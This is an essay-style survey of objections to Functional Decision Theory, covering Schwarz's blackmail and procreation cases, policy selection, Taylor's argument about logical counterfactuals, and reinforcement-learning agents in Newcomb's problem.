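Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections, including one to their treatment of blackmail. In their example, a blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. The release would hurt the blackmailer too, so the blackmailer makes the threat only after predicting that she will pay. FDT compares the results of each procedure she could follow. If her procedure is to pay, she loses $1,000. If it is to refuse, she loses $1,000,000, but only when the blackmailer wrongly expects payment, so refusing is better if this happens less than once in a thousand times. Under FDT, she should then refuse even when she is holding the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

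In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls such advice insane. He imagines someone who could escape ruin by paying a dollar, once, with no future blackmailers to deter. He says it is irrelevant that a person who refuses would probably never have been threatened, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. One defender replied that the victim might be a hypothetical version of the real person, existing only in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

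Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents who have already received the threat, those who follow CDT lose less. FDT agents do better only if we count the threats they never receive. He agrees that an engineer might care about this, but the engineer could instead build a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in. For such an agent, CDT also recommends refusing.

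Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A causalist will answer that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the agent's winnings also depend on what is already in the box. So the restriction can't help decide between the theories unless both sides first agree on what the outcome depends on.

In Schwarz's own counterexample, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. To use invented figures, suppose the man's life is worth 100 without children and 20 with them, and never having existed is worth 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended childlessness, there would be a 90 per cent chance that he had never existed. Under FDT, childlessness is then worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and having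 children is worth 20, so FDT recommends having them. CDT compares 100 with 20 and recommends childlessness.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the grandfather and every generation before him must have faced the same choice. If they all followed FDT perfectly, the story may be inconsistent, and if they didn't, the man's procedure still makes it more likely that he exists. Schwarz replied that he meant an imperfect link, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. His example is effective because the man accepts a miserable life to secure an existence he can already be certain of.

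Defenders can say that the man, like the blackmail victim, should consider what policy to have before considering his own position. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, meaning plans for what to do after each possible observation. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the Less Wrong user loops (2026), gives an example where choosing policies makes a difference. Each of 1,000 identical agents can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer receives $1,000,000, while volunteers get nothing back.

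If the agents all make the same observations, they all act alike, so nobody should volunteer. If each agent instead has a different serial number, an agent choosing a policy before learning hers can adopt the plan "volunteer if I am number 1", which is worth about $999,000 to her on average. An agent choosing only an act treats the other agents' decisions as separate from her own, because they respond to different observations, and loops thinks she would never volunteer. The policy makes 999 agents rich, but it requires number 1, who cares only about herself, to give up a dollar after learning that she can't benefit. Choosing policies therefore answers the complaint that FDT agents do badly overall, but not Schwarz's complaint about the person who has to carry out the plan.

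### If a computation had given a different answer

FDT makes every recommendation by comparing the outputs that one procedure might give, but a fixed procedure with fixed inputs gives only one output. If it outputs "one-box", supposing that it outputs "two-box" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 rather than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula also takes the graph G as given, and they don't know how an agent could work it out from observation and experiment.

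Schwarz explains why ordinary mathematical reasoning can't settle what would follow if the procedure gave a different output. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that method, if a procedure that actually outputs "one-box" had output "two-box", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent has to stop some of these consequences from following, and FDT has no rule for which ones. It also has no rule for what else to keep fixed, such as the procedure's outputs in other problems.

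An agent that gets such suppositions wrong may never discover the consequences. In transhumanist_atom_understander's *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (2026), a robot that guarantees the shortest route delivers a pizza after an hour. The customer produces a route that would have taken 15 minutes, but the robot insists that this route would have taken six hours. If the robot is deterministic, it is logically impossible for it to have chosen the other route on that occasion, so what happened can't show who is right. An agent with such mistaken beliefs could choose badly every time and still believe that each choice was the best available.

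Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that it is philosophical too, and that it probably has no solution. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To apply the formula, an agent must suppose that FDT, run on particular inputs, gives an output that it doesn't give.
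2. This is a "computational logical counterfactual", a supposition that contradicts the facts about what some program does. Other examples are supposing that a program stops when it actually runs forever, or the reverse.
3. Computational logical counterfactuals don't exist, because the question of what would be true if a program behaved differently is not well posed.
4. FDT is therefore ill-defined, and nobody can adequately formalise it.

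She works with mathematical theories such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These theories can prove every true statement that a given program stops with a given output. If consistent, they also refute every false statement about what a program that stops would output. A description in which the agent's program gives the wrong output therefore contradicts arithmetic. Causal suppositions are different, because we can describe a world in which a dry match is lit, with a slightly different past or a small miracle, without contradiction.

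The third step is the controversial one, and jessicata also defends a weaker conclusion, that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed. She limits her argument to the 2017 formula, so it does not cover timeless or updateless decision theory, or versions of EDT that assign probabilities to logical facts.

One possible reply, from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, is that mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if a conjecture were false before they know whether it is, even though one of the two answers is impossible. But those mathematicians don't know the answer yet, while an FDT agent who has worked out that she will one-box still has to consider what would follow if she didn't. A mathematician who has just proved a theorem has no comparable use for supposing it false. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent needs to work out only how a predictor's forecast would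 change along with her output, and that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them.

*Operationalizing FDT* offers another reply by trying to define the missing operation for graphs of logical causes. In the desert case, the agent sets the node "Does my algorithm pay?" to "yes", which saves her life and costs 1 unit, for a total of 999. Setting it to "no" gives 0. The calculation is straightforward once someone has drawn an arrow from that node to the driver's decision. Taylor's objection then becomes the question of what makes this graph correct.

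In some small formal models, each act remains possible in the sense that the agent's mathematical theory can't prove in advance which act she will choose. These models show that a deterministic agent can coherently compare several acts, at least in very simple worlds. Researchers have also found good ways to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so an agent can work out what is probable given that her procedure outputs "one-box". This method is closer to EDT than to the 2017 formula, and it doesn't give FDT's answers in every problem. Both approaches avoid Taylor's conclusion mainly by changing the theory she criticises.

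Even a full account of these suppositions would leave open which other agents are running the same procedure. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, two agents who know they both follow FDT cooperate because each is effectively choosing for both. But two such agents may have different beliefs, wants and programs, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* lists a notion of similarity among the things a full statement of FDT still needs. The answer is obvious for exact copies, which is why the twins make such a persuasive example. It is much less certain for a Predictor working from rough notes about the agent's character, and the formula can't be applied to that case until somebody decides what the notes depend on.

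### Programs that learn to one-box

Computer programs can face a Predictor in practice, because anyone with a copy of a program can find out what it will do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from trial and error which acts bring the most reward. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the usual methods assume the environment doesn't respond to the program's policy. They cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, when this assumption fails, programs that learn the value of each act can settle only on ratifiable policies.

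Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the Predictor responds to a program's general policy, and that the program nearly always one-boxes, so the opaque box is full. When the program occasionally takes both boxes, it receives $1,001,000 and learns that two-boxing pays more. As the program two-boxes more often, the Predictor begins to leave the opaque box empty. Two-boxing still pays $1,000 more than one-boxing on each occasion, so the program ends up two-boxing and receiving $1,000 each time.

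Aryal and colleagues built a program that evaluates its options differently. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind it, allows an agent to consider a set of hypotheses without assigning a probability to each. The agent values a policy by its result under the least favourable hypothesis:

value of a policy = the lowest value of λ × E(f) + b across the hypotheses

Here f is the total reward, E(f) is its expected value under a hypothesis, and λ is the weight of that hypothesis's probabilities. The term b accounts for what the policy would have earned in situations that the agent's observations have since ruled out. An ordinary agent ignores those situations. Including them makes the agent's later choices agree with the plan that looked best at the start, which is also what policy-choosing FDT agents aim for when they see a full box.

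In simple problems with finitely many outcomes, the program did better than agents using classical decision theories, and it found the optimal strategy for Newcomb's problem. "Optimal" here means earning the most when the Predictor responds to the policy, so a causalist can accept the result as advice about which program to install before the forecast. The result also doesn't count against EDT, since an evidentialist with accurate credences about the Predictor would take one box too.
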